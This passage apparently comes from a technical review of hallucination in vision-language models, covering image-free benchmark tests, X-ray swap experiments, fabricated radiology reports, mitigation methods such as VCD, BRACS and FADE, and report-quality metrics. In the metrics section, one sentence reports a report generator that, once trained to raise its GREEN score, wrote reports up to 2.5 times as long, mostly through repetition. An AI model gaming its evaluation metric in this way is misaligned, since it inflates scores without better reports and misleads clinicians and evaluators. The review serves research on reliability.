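Asking a benchmark's questions without the images is a simple way to test whether it requires vision. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models from late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, about images but never supplied the images. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. With the extra instructions that evaluations often include, most models did so 90 to 100% of the time. When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis based on a missing medical image, most of its answers named a disease.

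They also measured how much accuracy survived on six benchmarks:

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

Without images, four leading models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy on average, and medical benchmarks were at the upper end of the range. However, this ratio, called the mirage score, does not correct for lucky guesses. On questions with four options, a model that scores 50% with images and guesses at random without them would have a mirage score of 25/50 = 50%.

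Guessing can explain many of the correct answers that models give without seeing the image. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) tested five models on 4,751 medical questions without the images. At least one model was right on 61% of the multiple-choice questions, but at least one of five independent random guessers would have been right on 70%. On yes-or-no questions, the figures were 86% and 97%. The models probably tended to choose the same answers, which left more questions that none of them got right. The clearest evidence that models answered from the text alone came from the other open-ended questions, where at least one model was right on 17.5% and random guessing would almost never succeed.

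For their strongest result, Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion weights on the questions and answers of ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, without any images. On the held-out test questions, it beat the leading multimodal models and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average. Chance cannot explain this result, so the benchmark's text must contain patterns that reveal many answers, although this does not show that the multimodal models relied on the same patterns.

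How much accuracy survives depends heavily on the questions:

| Questions | With the image | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| POPE, as tested by Lan and colleagues | 94–98% | 50–57% |
| *HumanVQA* (2026) | 57–94% | 49–60% |
| Basic questions in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) | 40–69% | 5–9% |

The answer to half of POPE's questions is "yes", so chance accuracy is 50%. POPE requires some information from the image, but may not need much detail.

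A model that used the image may still give the same answer without it, because the image evidence may agree with the language prior. *Mirage Probes* (2026) therefore treats the comparison between the two answers only as a proxy.

### Hiding or replacing the object in question

When Lan and colleagues randomly deleted 75% of the visual tokens, POPE accuracy fell by only about 3 points for two of the models. The encoder had already mixed information between patches, so the remaining tokens may have described the deleted areas. But when the researchers blacked out 75% of the image itself, accuracy was still 76 to 81%.

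They then hid only the object in the question, by blacking out either its exact shape or a box around it. In a separate test, they used an image generator to replace the object with something unrelated. The table shows how often the models still answered that the object was present.

| Model | Original image | Outline blacked out | Box blacked out | Object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 90% | 74% | 35% |
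| Gemma 3 12B | 96% | 83% | 59% | 50% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93% | 75% | 44% | 27% |

A black outline can still reveal what the object was, so answering "yes" may be a reasonable inference. That is harder to argue when something else has replaced the object. The rest of the scene probably suggested the missing object, as a baseball field suggests a glove.

The models' false answers depended on parts of the image that did not show the object. With no image, the models had little preference for "yes" or "no", so the language prior alone does not explain such errors. Removing the whole image would therefore not reveal when an X-ray system reports a feeding tube because it detects a breathing tube.

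When Lan and colleagues removed the image and added "unknown" as an option, six of the seven models never chose it, and InternVL3-8B chose it 11% of the time.

### Swapping chest X-rays

In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a finding was present on a patient's film. They then repeated the question with another patient's film, for which the correct answer was either the same or the opposite. A perfect system would keep its answer in the first case and change it in the second.

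| System | Correct answers changed, same label | Correct answers changed, opposite label |
|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier on RAD-DINO features | 17.7% | 59.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% |

LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question. Mistral's answers changed about equally often after either swap, so the film affected them but the finding apparently did not. The other systems used the film, but they kept about half of their initially correct answers after a swap made those answers wrong.

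Ordinary accuracy hid much of this. A version of MedGemma that received only the question text scored 55.3% on the full set, ahead of LLaVA-Med (47.9%) and Mistral (46.6%). On a subset where every finding was present, it scored 91.8%, and a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on films with the finding and the accuracy on films without it, which removes the advantage of favouring "yes". It was 49.4% for the text-only model and 62 to 69% for the four systems that used the film. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored 50 to 73%.

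The swaps show which systems use the film, but not whether the others lack the evidence or fail to use it. The RAD-DINO classifier's better results do not settle this, because the multimodal systems use different encoders.

Text that already answers the question can reduce the film's influence further. In *ModaLens* (2026), MedGemma-27B answered 14 questions about each of 3,199 chest X-ray cases, with and without the radiologist's report. Swapping the film changed 20.9% of its answers when it had no report and 4.3% when it had one. Most replacement films came from the same patient, so many answers should have stayed the same, and the drop between the two conditions is more informative than either percentage. The drop suggests that a report generator given an earlier report could copy from it and miss a change on the new film.

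### Whole reports from a black image

*Carving Radiology Reports at Their Evidential Joints* (2026) gave seven report generators a completely black image. The table compares each system's output with its average over 500 real films. The count of positive findings covers 12 types and includes uncertain findings.

| System | Sentences, real films | Sentences, black image | Positive findings, real films | Positive findings, black image |
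|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAIRA-2 (grounded mode) | 5.5 | 6 | 0.9 | 0 |
| ChEX | 6.7 | 6 | 2.9 | 1 |
| CURE | 41.4 | 36 | 4.3 | 3 |
| PriorRG | 3.7 | 3 | 2.2 | 1 |
| R2Gen-Mamba | 4.6 | 4 | 0.6 | 1 |
| RGRG | 7.8 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| RadCarve | 7.0 | 1 | 1.6 | 0 |

Every system wrote some text for the black image. CURE reported "a new left lower lobe opacity, which may represent pneumonia". MAIRA-2 invented no disease, but its six sentences covered two of the 12 types of finding, which it must have described as absent. RadCarve, which the paper introduces, first decides which parts of the chest to describe. It wrote only one sentence, but that sentence compared the image with an earlier examination that did not exist.

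The test used only one black image, so the table gives one example per system, not a rate. A black image is also unlike anything in ordinary training data. These systems were trained on reports on real films, which did little to teach them to report that an image is unusable.

Errors on real scans are stronger evidence that some statements come from priors. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) found that Merlin, which writes reports on abdominal CT scans, stated that the patient had had a hysterectomy in 84% of reports. The rate was 86% among patients whose radiologist had described a prostate. CT-CHAT, which reports on chest CT, mentioned atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) in 57% of cases where the radiologist did and 49% where the radiologist did not. For NV-Reason-CT, the rates were 47% and 11%. A mention of atelectasis therefore multiplies the odds that the radiologist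 also reported it by about 4.3 for NV-Reason-CT, but by only 1.2 for CT-CHAT.

Corbière and colleagues also scored a fixed report that describes a normal examination and never uses the image. On MIMIC-CXR, this template had 2.53 clinically significant errors per report. Only three of ten chest X-ray models did significantly better, and the best had 2.08. For CT, 38 of 41 model-dataset combinations did significantly worse than the template, because the models added more unsupported findings than they correctly recovered.

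### Why errors cluster late in a caption

False objects usually appear late in a caption. *From Token Correction to Claim Admission* (2026) split 1,500 LLaVA-1.5 captions into claims. The share of false objects rose from 4.1% in the first claim to 6.8% in the second, 9.7% in the third and 17.9% from the fourth onwards. In all eight models that *IKOD* examined, false objects appeared later than real ones, by 5 to 22% of the caption's length. In *HalDec-Bench* (2025), however, errors were most common in the second to fourth sentences and became rarer after the sixth, where captions often end with general remarks.

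Early errors may be one cause of later ones. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025) found that removing false objects from the second sentence made false objects less likely in later sentences. *CLOSE* (2026) measured the effect of a model's own caption by asking about each object with and without that caption in the prompt. Including the caption raised by 6 to 10 percentage points the share of false objects that the model confirmed. But the model changed its answer to "yes" for only 14 to 24% of the false objects it had denied without the caption, so the caption only partly explains the errors.

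Objects mentioned late in a caption may also be harder to recognize. In the same study, a single fixed cutoff for accepting objects wrongly rejected 5 to 18% of the real objects from the first fifth of the captions and 30 to 50% of those from the last fifth. Models probably mention obvious objects before small or partly hidden ones.

A model may also run out of things it can recognize before it has written a caption of the usual length. In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) cropped photographs to about a third of their area, which left fewer objects to describe. False objects then appeared earlier in the captions, as they also did when the prompt already described part of the photograph and asked for other details, so length alone cannot explain when they appear. Many false objects also recurred across prompts. When the researchers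 used five different prompts for each photograph, about 70% of false mentions were of objects that appeared under more than one prompt.

An object's position in a caption can mislead researchers who try to detect hallucinations from a model's internal signals. Chen and colleagues predicted which objects were false using only their position in the caption. This gave an average AUROC of 79.7% over six models, close to the 81.3% of the best detector, which measures attention to the image. When the researchers deleted the sentences before an object, that detector rated the object less likely to be false, and the change in position accounted for about 93% of the shift in LLaVA-1.5-13B. With a prompt that made false objects appear earlier, detectors that relied on position did little better than chance. Low attention to the image may therefore be associated with hallucination partly because both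 occur late in the text.

These studies all used photographs. X-ray reports often follow a fixed anatomical order, so their errors may not cluster at the end in the same way.

### Humanity's First Exam and longer reasoning

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants, and 58% include an image. The five best models answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single try. A stricter score requires 16 correct answers per group, from four tries at each of the four variants. On this score, the same five models averaged 86%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

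If errors fell at random, GPT-6.2 Astra's single-try accuracy of 97.8% would give a score of 0.978¹⁶, or about 70%. Its actual score is much higher because its errors were concentrated on a few questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong and half from questions it got wrong only sometimes.

These scores do not estimate how often the models err in everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development. Individual answers from people were correct 90.8% of the time on the original question in each group.

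Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers across the 18 models. The most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). In another 8%, the model answered the familiar version of a question and missed a changed detail, which looks like the effect of a language prior. A language model assigned these causes, and a second one attributed 72% of wrong answers to perception.

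Longer reasoning helped much less with vision than with mathematics. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its strict score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and algorithmic questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. There was no sign of harm, although the test graded only final answers, not false statements made during the reasoning. Asadi and colleagues found that extended reasoning raised accuracy both with and without the images, so better scores after longer reasoning do not necessarily mean that a model is reading the image better.

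A "perception error" in this classification means only that the answer misdescribes the image. The model may have miscounted the mugs because the encoder merged two of them, or because the decoder failed to use tokens that showed them separately. Researchers could look for the cause inside an open model, but the companies behind the top-ranked models have not published full details of how images enter them. Some may not use a visual prefix like those in LLaVA and MAIRA-1.

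## Trials of methods to reduce hallucination

Testing a method to reduce hallucination also tests an idea about what causes it. If a decoder relies too much on its language prior, weakening the prior should reduce hallucination. If the visual tokens lack the evidence, no change to decoding can supply it, and only a different encoder or further training could help.

### Subtracting the scores from a distorted image

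Visual contrastive decoding (VCD), a method from 2024, runs the decoder twice for every token, once with the real image v and once with a copy v′ distorted by random noise. It gives each possible next token y the score

s(y) = (1 + α) log p(y | v, h) − α log p(y | v′, h)

where h is the text so far and α, usually 1, sets the strength of the contrast. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The noisy image provides an estimate of the language prior, so the subtraction penalizes words that the decoder would have written anyway.

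Suppose a film shows no pacemaker, the report so far reads "A pacemaker is", and the next word is either "present" or "absent". With α = 1, the exponential of the score is p(y | v, h)² / p(y | v′, h).

| Next word | Real film | Noisy film | Exponential of the score | After the contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "present" | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| "absent" | 0.45 | 0.20 | 1.01 | 0.73 |

Greedy decoding would have written "present", and the contrast corrects it. VCD also excludes any token whose probability with the real image is below some fraction, often 10%, of the top token's. Otherwise, VCD could choose an absurd word because it is even less likely with the noisy image.

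The contrast in effect counts the image evidence twice. This corrects a decoder that underweights the image, but causes one that already weighs it properly to overweight it. In the earlier example, the film raised the probability of effusion from 0.05 to 0.34. If the noisy film gives exactly the prior, the contrast multiplies the odds by ten again, giving odds of 100 to 19, or a probability of 0.84. The decoder would then report an effusion and be right on about 34 of every 100 such films, instead of the 66 it would get right by reporting none.

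*FADE* (Guo, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared VCD with greedy decoding on LLaVA-1.5, using photographs, and found mixed results. With VCD, accuracy on POPE, a yes-or-no test of object presence, rose from 88.5% to 89.9% when the absent objects were chosen at random, but fell from 85.1% to 81.2% when they were objects that often appear alongside those in the picture. One likely reason is that the contrast also doubles the evidence from the rest of the scene, since noise hides the whole scene and not just the object in question. A dinner table, for example, makes a fork more probable whether or not there is one.

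VCD also raised the share of captions with a false object (CHAIRₛ) from 49.8% to 58.6%. Jana, Mittal and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering*, found that VCD lowered this share from 56.6% to 49.2% when the decoder drew its words at random. But ordinary greedy decoding gave an even lower share, 47.8%, and its captions mentioned more of the objects actually in the image. VCD's second run also takes time, and in Guo and colleagues' measurements VCD raised the time per answer from 118 to 285 milliseconds.

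### Writing X-ray reports one category at a time

CWCD, a method from Srivastava and colleagues, applies the same contrast to chest X-rays, but blacks out part of the image instead of adding noise. It divides the findings into eight categories, such as the pleura, the heart, and tubes and devices. For the pleura, it contrasts the full image with a copy in which the relevant regions are blacked out.

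CWCD also writes each category separately, without the text of the other categories in context. This removes cues from findings that often occur together, such as "cardiomegaly" and "pulmonary oedema". Each category has its own small set of about 500,000 additional weights, trained only on that category's part of the reports.

The researchers tested the two changes separately on 912 films. The first score below measures agreement on 55 types of finding. The second, RadGraph F1, compares the findings and body parts named in the two reports and the relations between them.

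| Version | Findings F1 | RadGraph F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole report, ordinary decoding | 62.1 | 24.1 |
| Whole report, with contrast | 60.0 | 24.7 |
| By category, ordinary decoding | 62.6 | 27.3 |
| By category, with contrast | 62.5 | 28.0 |

Most of the improvement came from writing reports by category. The contrast lowered the findings score for whole reports and barely changed it for reports written by category, even though it used unusually good masks, taken from radiologists' own markings and eye movements on the same films.

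With both changes, precision rose from 65.5 to 68.6 and recall fell from 63.4 to 61.1, so the system reported fewer unsupported findings but omitted more real ones. The trade-off was better on IU-Xray, a collection from other hospitals, where a trained detector supplied the regions. Precision rose from 81.9 to 89.2, and recall fell from 83.8 to 82.6.

The gain from separate categories fits the idea that earlier text causes some false findings. But each set of weights also specialized in one part of the chest, which could help by itself. A fairer test would use the same specialized weights with and without the text of the other categories. CWCD is also slow because it runs the decoder twice per token in all eight categories.

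### BRACS and attention to the image

Jana and colleagues used their method, BRACS, to test the idea that decoders hallucinate when they attend too little to the image. They first measured attention at about 3,000 object mentions in 500 LLaVA-1.5 captions, averaging the pre-softmax scores over all heads and visual tokens. They then sorted the mentions by attention into nine groups of equal size. In the group with the least attention, about 28% of the objects were hallucinated, compared with roughly 9 to 12% in the groups with more.

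This measurement does not show that low attention causes errors. Jana and colleagues did not control for an object's position in the caption, which Chen and colleagues found to predict errors almost as well as attention does. A better test is to raise the attention and see whether errors decrease.

Let x be the decoder's vector at the current position and a(x) the average attention score for the image. Since the image's keys are already fixed, the researchers treat a(x) as a linear function, g·x, where g is a vector they can calculate directly. When a(x) falls below a threshold τ, BRACS makes the smallest change to x that restores it:

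x ← x + [(τ − a(x)) / ‖g‖²] g

For example, if the score is −7 and the threshold is −5, this raises the score by exactly 2. If the score is already above the threshold, x does not change.

With greedy decoding, the share of LLaVA-1.5 captions containing a false object fell from 47.8% to 40.0%. Recall, the share of real objects mentioned, fell only from 78.9% to 77.3%, so most of the improvement did not come from shorter or vaguer captions. On Qwen-VL-Chat, another model from 2023, the share of captions containing a false object fell from 46.6% to 40.8% and recall rose slightly. Generation ran at 80% of its normal speed.

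These results suggest that LLaVA-1.5 had usable evidence for some of the objects it got wrong. It is less clear whether attention was the reason. In a variant that changed only the query, the share of captions with a false object fell by 1.8 points, compared with 7.8 points for the full method. If both versions raised attention to the image by similar amounts, most of the full method's benefit came from other effects of changing x, such as changes to the keys and values available for later words.

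BRACS also raises attention to the whole image rather than to the place where the object should be. That may be why its POPE accuracy on LLaVA-1.5 rose from 86.3% to 89.1% when the absent objects were chosen at random, but only from 83.6% to 83.7% when they were commonly associated with objects in the image. An X-ray system that attended more to the whole film might still miss the tip of a feeding tube.

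### SAGE and attention sinks

*SAGE* (Shukla and Kira, 2026) links hallucination to attention sinks, reporting that 88.4% of hallucination errors came within five tokens after a sink. However, it identified sinks from a fixed list of punctuation marks and conjunctions such as "and", which are common in captions. If every seventh token were on the list, five of the six tokens between two sinks (83%) would come within five tokens after a sink. Without the corresponding figure for correct words, the 88.4% is weak evidence that sinks are related to errors.

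At each sink, SAGE compares two maps of the image. One shows where the sink token attends, and the other uses gradients to estimate which areas most influenced the decoder's choice of nouns and adjectives since the previous sink. If the overlap between the maps is above 0.5, SAGE sharpens the attention to the image. Otherwise, it spreads the attention more widely.

With SAGE, 21.3% of LLaVA-1.5's captions mentioned an object that was not in the image, compared with 25.7% for the best of six other methods. On AMBER, another captioning test, SAGE's captions also covered more of the real objects (57.2%, against at most 52.6% for the other methods), so it did not reduce false objects by describing less. The main comparison omits ordinary greedy decoding, which makes the total improvement hard to judge. On Qwen2-VL, the newest model tested, one other method did slightly better than SAGE, with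 20.1% against 21.1%.

Making the adjustment every ten tokens instead of at the sinks gave 39.4% on LLaVA-1.5. Shukla and Kira take this as evidence that sinks are the right moments to intervene. But sinks probably occur more often than every ten tokens, so the two versions may also differ in how often they intervene. The results also depended heavily on the settings. Across six combinations of sharpening and spreading strengths, the share of captions with a false object ranged from 29.7% to 39.7% on LLaVA-1.5 and from 27.3% to 41.7% on Qwen2-VL.

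### FADE and the feed-forward layers

Guo and colleagues trace language priors to the decoder's feed-forward layers. They used the logit lens on LLaVA-1.5-7B before and after each attention and feed-forward step. For each step, they calculated how much it raised the score of the correct answer relative to the wrong one:

C = Δ(correct answer) − Δ(wrong answer)

They did this for 50 of POPE's harder questions, of which the model had answered 40 correctly and 10 incorrectly.

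| Model's answer | Attention, all layers | Feed-forward, all layers | Feed-forward, layers 16 to 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (40) | +1.2 | +1.7 | +8.4 |
| Wrong (10) | +0.8 | −2.0 | −3.5 |

Attention favoured the correct answer in both groups on average, but the feed-forward steps in layers 16 to 22 favoured the answer the model eventually gave. Guo and colleagues conclude that these layers introduce language priors that override the visual evidence.

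Ten wrong answers are enough to suggest where to intervene in this model on this type of question, but not to establish how hallucinations arise in general. The table gives averages, which one or two extreme cases could produce. Even if all ten had shown the pattern, a 95% confidence interval for its true frequency among such errors would extend down to 69%.

Testing more questions of the same kind would not settle the interpretation either. When a model answers wrongly, some of its layers must have favoured the wrong answer, so finding those layers does not show that they contain a language prior. The same layers strongly favoured the correct answer in the other 40 cases, so they may turn whatever information the decoder has gathered, right or wrong, into an answer. Running the same questions without the image would help distinguish between these explanations.

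FADE weakens the feed-forward output at one chosen layer:

new vector = vector after attention + (1 − α) × feed-forward output

With α = 0.6 at layer 18, LLaVA-1.5's average F1 score on POPE rose from 86.0 to 86.3. For captions, the best setting removed the feed-forward output of layer 20 entirely (α = 1). The share of captions with a false object fell from 49.8% to 46.6%, a difference of 16 captions across 500 photographs. Recall also fell, from 80.6% to 78.7%.

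Removing the output of layer 16, 17, 18 or 19 instead made captions worse, with shares between 51.2% and 60.0%. If all these layers mainly inserted false priors, removing any one of them should have helped. FADE's advantage is that it adds only about 3% to the time per answer.

### Preference training with image-dependent pairs

Preference training changes the model's weights. In its usual form, each example has an image v, a better answer y⁺ and a worse answer y⁻. Let π be the model in training and π₀ a frozen copy from before this stage. The change in an answer's log-probability is

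r(y, v) = log π(y | v) − log π₀(y | v)

and the loss is

L = −log σ(β[r(y⁺, v) − r(y⁻, v)])

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and β sets how strongly the loss responds. At the start π equals π₀, so both changes are zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69.

A model can often learn these preferences from the text alone. Suppose most of the worse answers in the training data describe a nonexistent effusion, while the better ones state that there is none. The model could double the probability of "no effusion" and halve that of "small effusion" for every film. With β = 1, the loss would then drop to −log(4/5) = 0.22 without the model learning anything about reading films. The model would invent fewer effusions but miss more real ones.

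An image-dependent pair keeps the answer y the same and changes the image. One film, v⁺, supports the answer and the other, v⁻, does not:

L = −log σ(β[r(y, v⁺) − r(y, v⁻)])

If training makes "small effusion" half as likely for both films, the two terms cancel and the loss stays at 0.69. The loss can fall only if the probability changes differently for the two films, so a shift in the language prior does not reduce it.

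How much the model learns from such a pair depends on the choice of v⁻. If v⁻ is black, the model only has to tell a film from a black rectangle. Another patient's film is harder to distinguish from v⁺, but it may differ in many irrelevant ways, such as the presence of tubes. The most informative pair would be two films that differ only in the effusion. The loss also depends only on how much more likely the answer is given v⁺ than given v⁻, so a model can lower it by making the answer less likely for v⁻ without making it more likely for v⁺.

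To measure the benefit, researchers could train copies of one report generator on each kind of pair, using the same films, and then swap films as Lotfinia and colleagues did. If a copy hallucinated less but did not respond more strongly to the swap, that would suggest it had mostly learned to be cautious.

### Supervising image patches and findings directly

Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, give the visual tokens target words, which standard training lacks. For an object such as a cat, they apply the logit lens to each visual token s in the last layer to get p(cat | s), and add this loss to the usual one at half weight:

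L = −(average of log p(cat | s) inside the cat's box) − (average of log[1 − p(cat | s)] outside it)

They compared this with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. The table shows accuracy on POPE questions in which the absent objects are common. In the first two rows, the training data also consisted of questions about whether objects were present. In the third, the model was trained only on phrases that refer to objects in photographs.

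| Model and training data | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | With patch supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, object questions | 86.2% | 90.0% | 92.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, object questions | 86.8% | 90.5% | 93.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, referring phrases | 86.8% | 86.3% | 87.9% |

The third row best shows whether the benefit carries over to other tasks, and the gain over the original model in that row was 1.1 points. Accuracy on general questions changed by less than half a point, but the models got better at pointing to the centres of objects whose types were absent from their training. LLaVA-1.5's median error fell from 13.6 to 9.2 pixels, whereas ordinary fine-tuning reduced it only to 13.0.

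Esmaeilkhani and Latecki suggest that image content becomes diluted as the decoder mixes visual and text tokens. The causal mask makes this unlikely when the image comes before the text. Later words do not attend to the last layer's output at the image positions, so any benefit must come from changes to earlier layers. The boxes may instead have taught the model to recognize objects better. For X-rays, this approach would need many films with marked findings, and negative findings such as "no effusion" are hard to mark with a box.

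Li and colleagues' graph-supervised alignment trains a report generator without bounding boxes, using one learned query for each of 14 types of finding. Each query collects relevant information from the film and from the radiologist's report. Training makes the two results similar when the film and report come from the same patient, and different when they come from different patients. A graph links related findings, such as those in the same part of the chest.

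Two patients may both have an effusion, and training should not push their representations fully apart, so the method also uses softer targets. If two of the three patients in a batch have an effusion, the film of one of them gets a target of 0.67 for its own report, 0.24 for the other report with an effusion and 0.09 for the report without one. A similar loss aligns whole films with whole reports. The developers discard the queries and the graph after training, so generating a report takes no longer than before.

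On MIMIC-CXR, the method improved RadCliQ from 1.221 to 1.145 (lower is better). A random graph gave 1.167, so about 70% of the gain did not depend on the medical relations in the graph. Because the decoder stayed frozen, the improvement had to come from changes in the visual tokens. The original tokens either lacked some of the evidence or encoded it in a form the decoder could not use well.

The study doesn't count hallucinations directly, and its results for individual findings improved only slightly. The AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, rose from 0.647 to 0.676 for oedema, from 0.766 to 0.771 for effusion and from 0.545 to 0.551 for pneumothorax. A report generator this close to chance on pneumothorax will keep making errors about it, even if its sentences closely match the radiologist's.

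### Smaller gains on newer models

Guo and colleagues also tested several decoding methods on newer models, including PAI, which strengthens attention to the image at every step. The table shows the percentage of captions with a false object.

| Model | Greedy decoding | PAI | VCD | FADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.8 | 35.6 | 58.6 | 46.6 |
| InternVL3-8B | 29.2 | 29.6 | 31.4 | 31.0 |
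| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 36.6 | 37.2 | 32.4 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 57.4 | 55.4 | 26.6 | 55.8 |

PAI's large gain on LLaVA-1.5 almost disappeared on the newer models, and no method improved on greedy decoding for InternVL3. Guo and colleagues suggest that stronger models have better-tuned language priors, which leave less to correct. Too little attention to the image may have been a weakness of LLaVA-1.5 that later training reduced. BRACS might therefore also help newer models less, but Jana and colleagues tested it only on the two models from 2023.

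VCD achieved the one large gain, on Qwen3-VL, probably mostly because its captions mention fewer objects. The share of captions with a false object fell by more than half, but the share of mentioned objects that were false (CHAIRᵢ) fell only from 10.3% to 8.0%. If false objects were spread randomly over the captions, these numbers would imply about eight objects per caption with greedy decoding and about four with VCD. Guo and colleagues do not report recall or caption length for this model, so this is only an estimate. The same calculation works well for VISTA, which adds a precomputed direction to the decoder's vectors. On LLaVA-1.5, VISTA cut the share of captions with a false object to 19.2%. The calculation predicts 23% fewer correct mentions, and measured recall fell by 22%, from 80.6% to 62.6%.

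Results for the same model can differ between studies by as much as the methods' reported gains. On POPE's harder questions, PAI left LLaVA-1.5's accuracy almost unchanged in Guo and colleagues' tests but lowered it by 5.2 points in Jana and colleagues'. FADE's most striking result was on InstructBLIP, an older model, where it lowered the share of false objects from 38.5% to 14.0%. But *SAKED* (Li, Kong and colleagues, 2026), which tests a method that contrasts decoder layers, reports 13.3% for the same model with ordinary greedy decoding. Much of FADE's apparent gain may therefore come from an unusually poor baseline.

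None of these trials sorted the errors by cause before applying the method. Veikherman and colleagues did, and found that boosting attention to an object corrected a larger share of the errors where their probe had found evidence than of the other errors. Repeating that test with BRACS or VCD would show whether the method mainly corrects errors where the decoder had evidence but did not use it. For X-ray reports, researchers would also need to count new omissions, because a method that omits one real effusion for every invented one it removes does not make the reports more accurate.

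## Benchmark evaluations of radiology reports, with and without located findings

To compare report generators on thousands of films, researchers need a program that counts errors. Most of these programs compare the generated findings section with the one the radiologist wrote, but they differ widely in what they count as an error.

### What automatic scores measure

If the radiologist wrote "There is no pleural effusion or pneumothorax" and the system leaves out "no", the two texts share six words in the same order. ROUGE-L divides twice that number by the total number of words in both texts, which gives 2 × 6/(6 + 7) = 0.92. "The pleural spaces are clear" means the same as the original but shares only the word "pleural" with it, so it scores 2 × 1/(5 + 7) = 0.17, far below the false sentence. In a 60-word report, dropping one "no" lowers the score only from 1 to 0.99. BLEU, which counts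 matching runs of up to four words, has the same weakness.

Label scores, such as the F1 score over 14 types of finding, ignore the wording. CheXbert, a widely used labeller, would normally catch the missing "no". But it gives a small left effusion the same label as a large right one, and a well-placed feeding tube the same label as a misplaced one. Micro-F1 pools all the labels, while macro-F1 averages the scores for the 14 categories, so a rare finding counts as much as a common one.

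RadGraph F1 can penalize "right" for "left", but it gives every item the same weight, however serious the mistake.

RadFact, introduced in *MAIRA-2* (Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues, 2024), uses a language model to compare whole statements. It splits both reports into sentences with one finding each, then checks whether each sentence follows from the other report. Logical precision is the share of generated sentences that follow from the radiologist's report, and logical recall is the share of the radiologist's sentences that follow from the generated report. Suppose the system writes "small left effusion", "enlarged heart" and "no pneumothorax", and the radiologist wrote "small left effusion", "normal heart", "no pneumothorax" and "feeding tube tip too high". Precision is 2/3 and recall is 2/4. RadFact marks each sentence only as right or wrong, so a sentence that correctly reports a pneumothorax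 but misstates its change in size counts the same as one that invents a pneumothorax.

Newer scores agree with radiologists better than older ones do. Corbière and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On ReXVal, a set of 200 report pairs in which radiologists counted the errors, their own score reached 0.79, close to the 0.81 between radiologists. GREEN had reached 0.63, and Bannur and colleagues give 0.59 for RadFact. On the output of real report generators, the new score reached only 0.52, though this was more than twice the best earlier result. Radiologists also disagree with each other about which errors matter. On CT reports, τ between them was 0.69 for the total number of errors and 0.40 for the number of significant ones.

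A score can also become a less reliable measure of report quality once developers train systems to raise it. Corbière and colleagues cite a system that, after being trained to raise its GREEN score, wrote reports up to 2.5 times as long, mostly through repetition.

### MAIRA-2's inputs and results

MAIRA-2, the report generator that Bouzid and colleagues steered with sparse autoencoder features, takes the current frontal film and can also take a side view and the earlier film and report. It also takes three short sections of the current report: the indication, the technique (which views the hospital took) and the comparison (which earlier examinations the radiologist consulted). Each image becomes 1,369 visual tokens, so three images fill 4,107 positions, more than the 4,096 that Vicuna was built for. Bannur and colleagues therefore rescaled the position encoding to fit a longer input.

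| Score on MIMIC-CXR | MAIRA-1 | MAIRA-2 |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 28.9 | 38.4 |
| Macro-F1, 14 categories | 38.6 | 41.6 |
| RadFact logical precision | 48.3 | 52.9 |
| RadFact logical recall | 47.2 | 48.2 |
| Significant errors per report, counted by GPT-4 | 2.41 | 2.21 |

Word overlap rose by a third, but the share of the radiologist's statements that the generated report covered rose by only one percentage point. Nearly half of MAIRA-2's sentences still did not follow from the radiologist's report. MAIRA-2 also had more training data than MAIRA-1, with 510,848 examples from several hospital systems, so the extra inputs may not explain all the gains.

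The researchers tested the inputs in two ways. Removing an input from both training and testing shows what a system gains from having it. Removing it only at test time shows how much the trained model relies on it. These results are for 2,181 films of patients who had an earlier examination:

| Inputs removed | ROUGE-L | Macro-F1 | Reports with a comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4 | 43.7 | 85.6% |
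| Earlier film and report, in training and testing | 38.2 | 40.0 | 82.8% |
| Comparison section, in training and testing | 34.9 | 41.9 | 86.4% |
| Both, in training and testing | 33.9 | 39.3 | 75.8% |
| Earlier film and report, in testing only | 37.9 | 39.2 | 72.9% |
| Both, in testing only | 27.3 | 35.8 | 38.6% |

The earlier examination mainly improved the findings, and the comparison section mainly improved the wording. Much of the improvement in findings may come from the earlier report, since it lists findings that are often still present. The experiment did not test the report separately from the earlier film.

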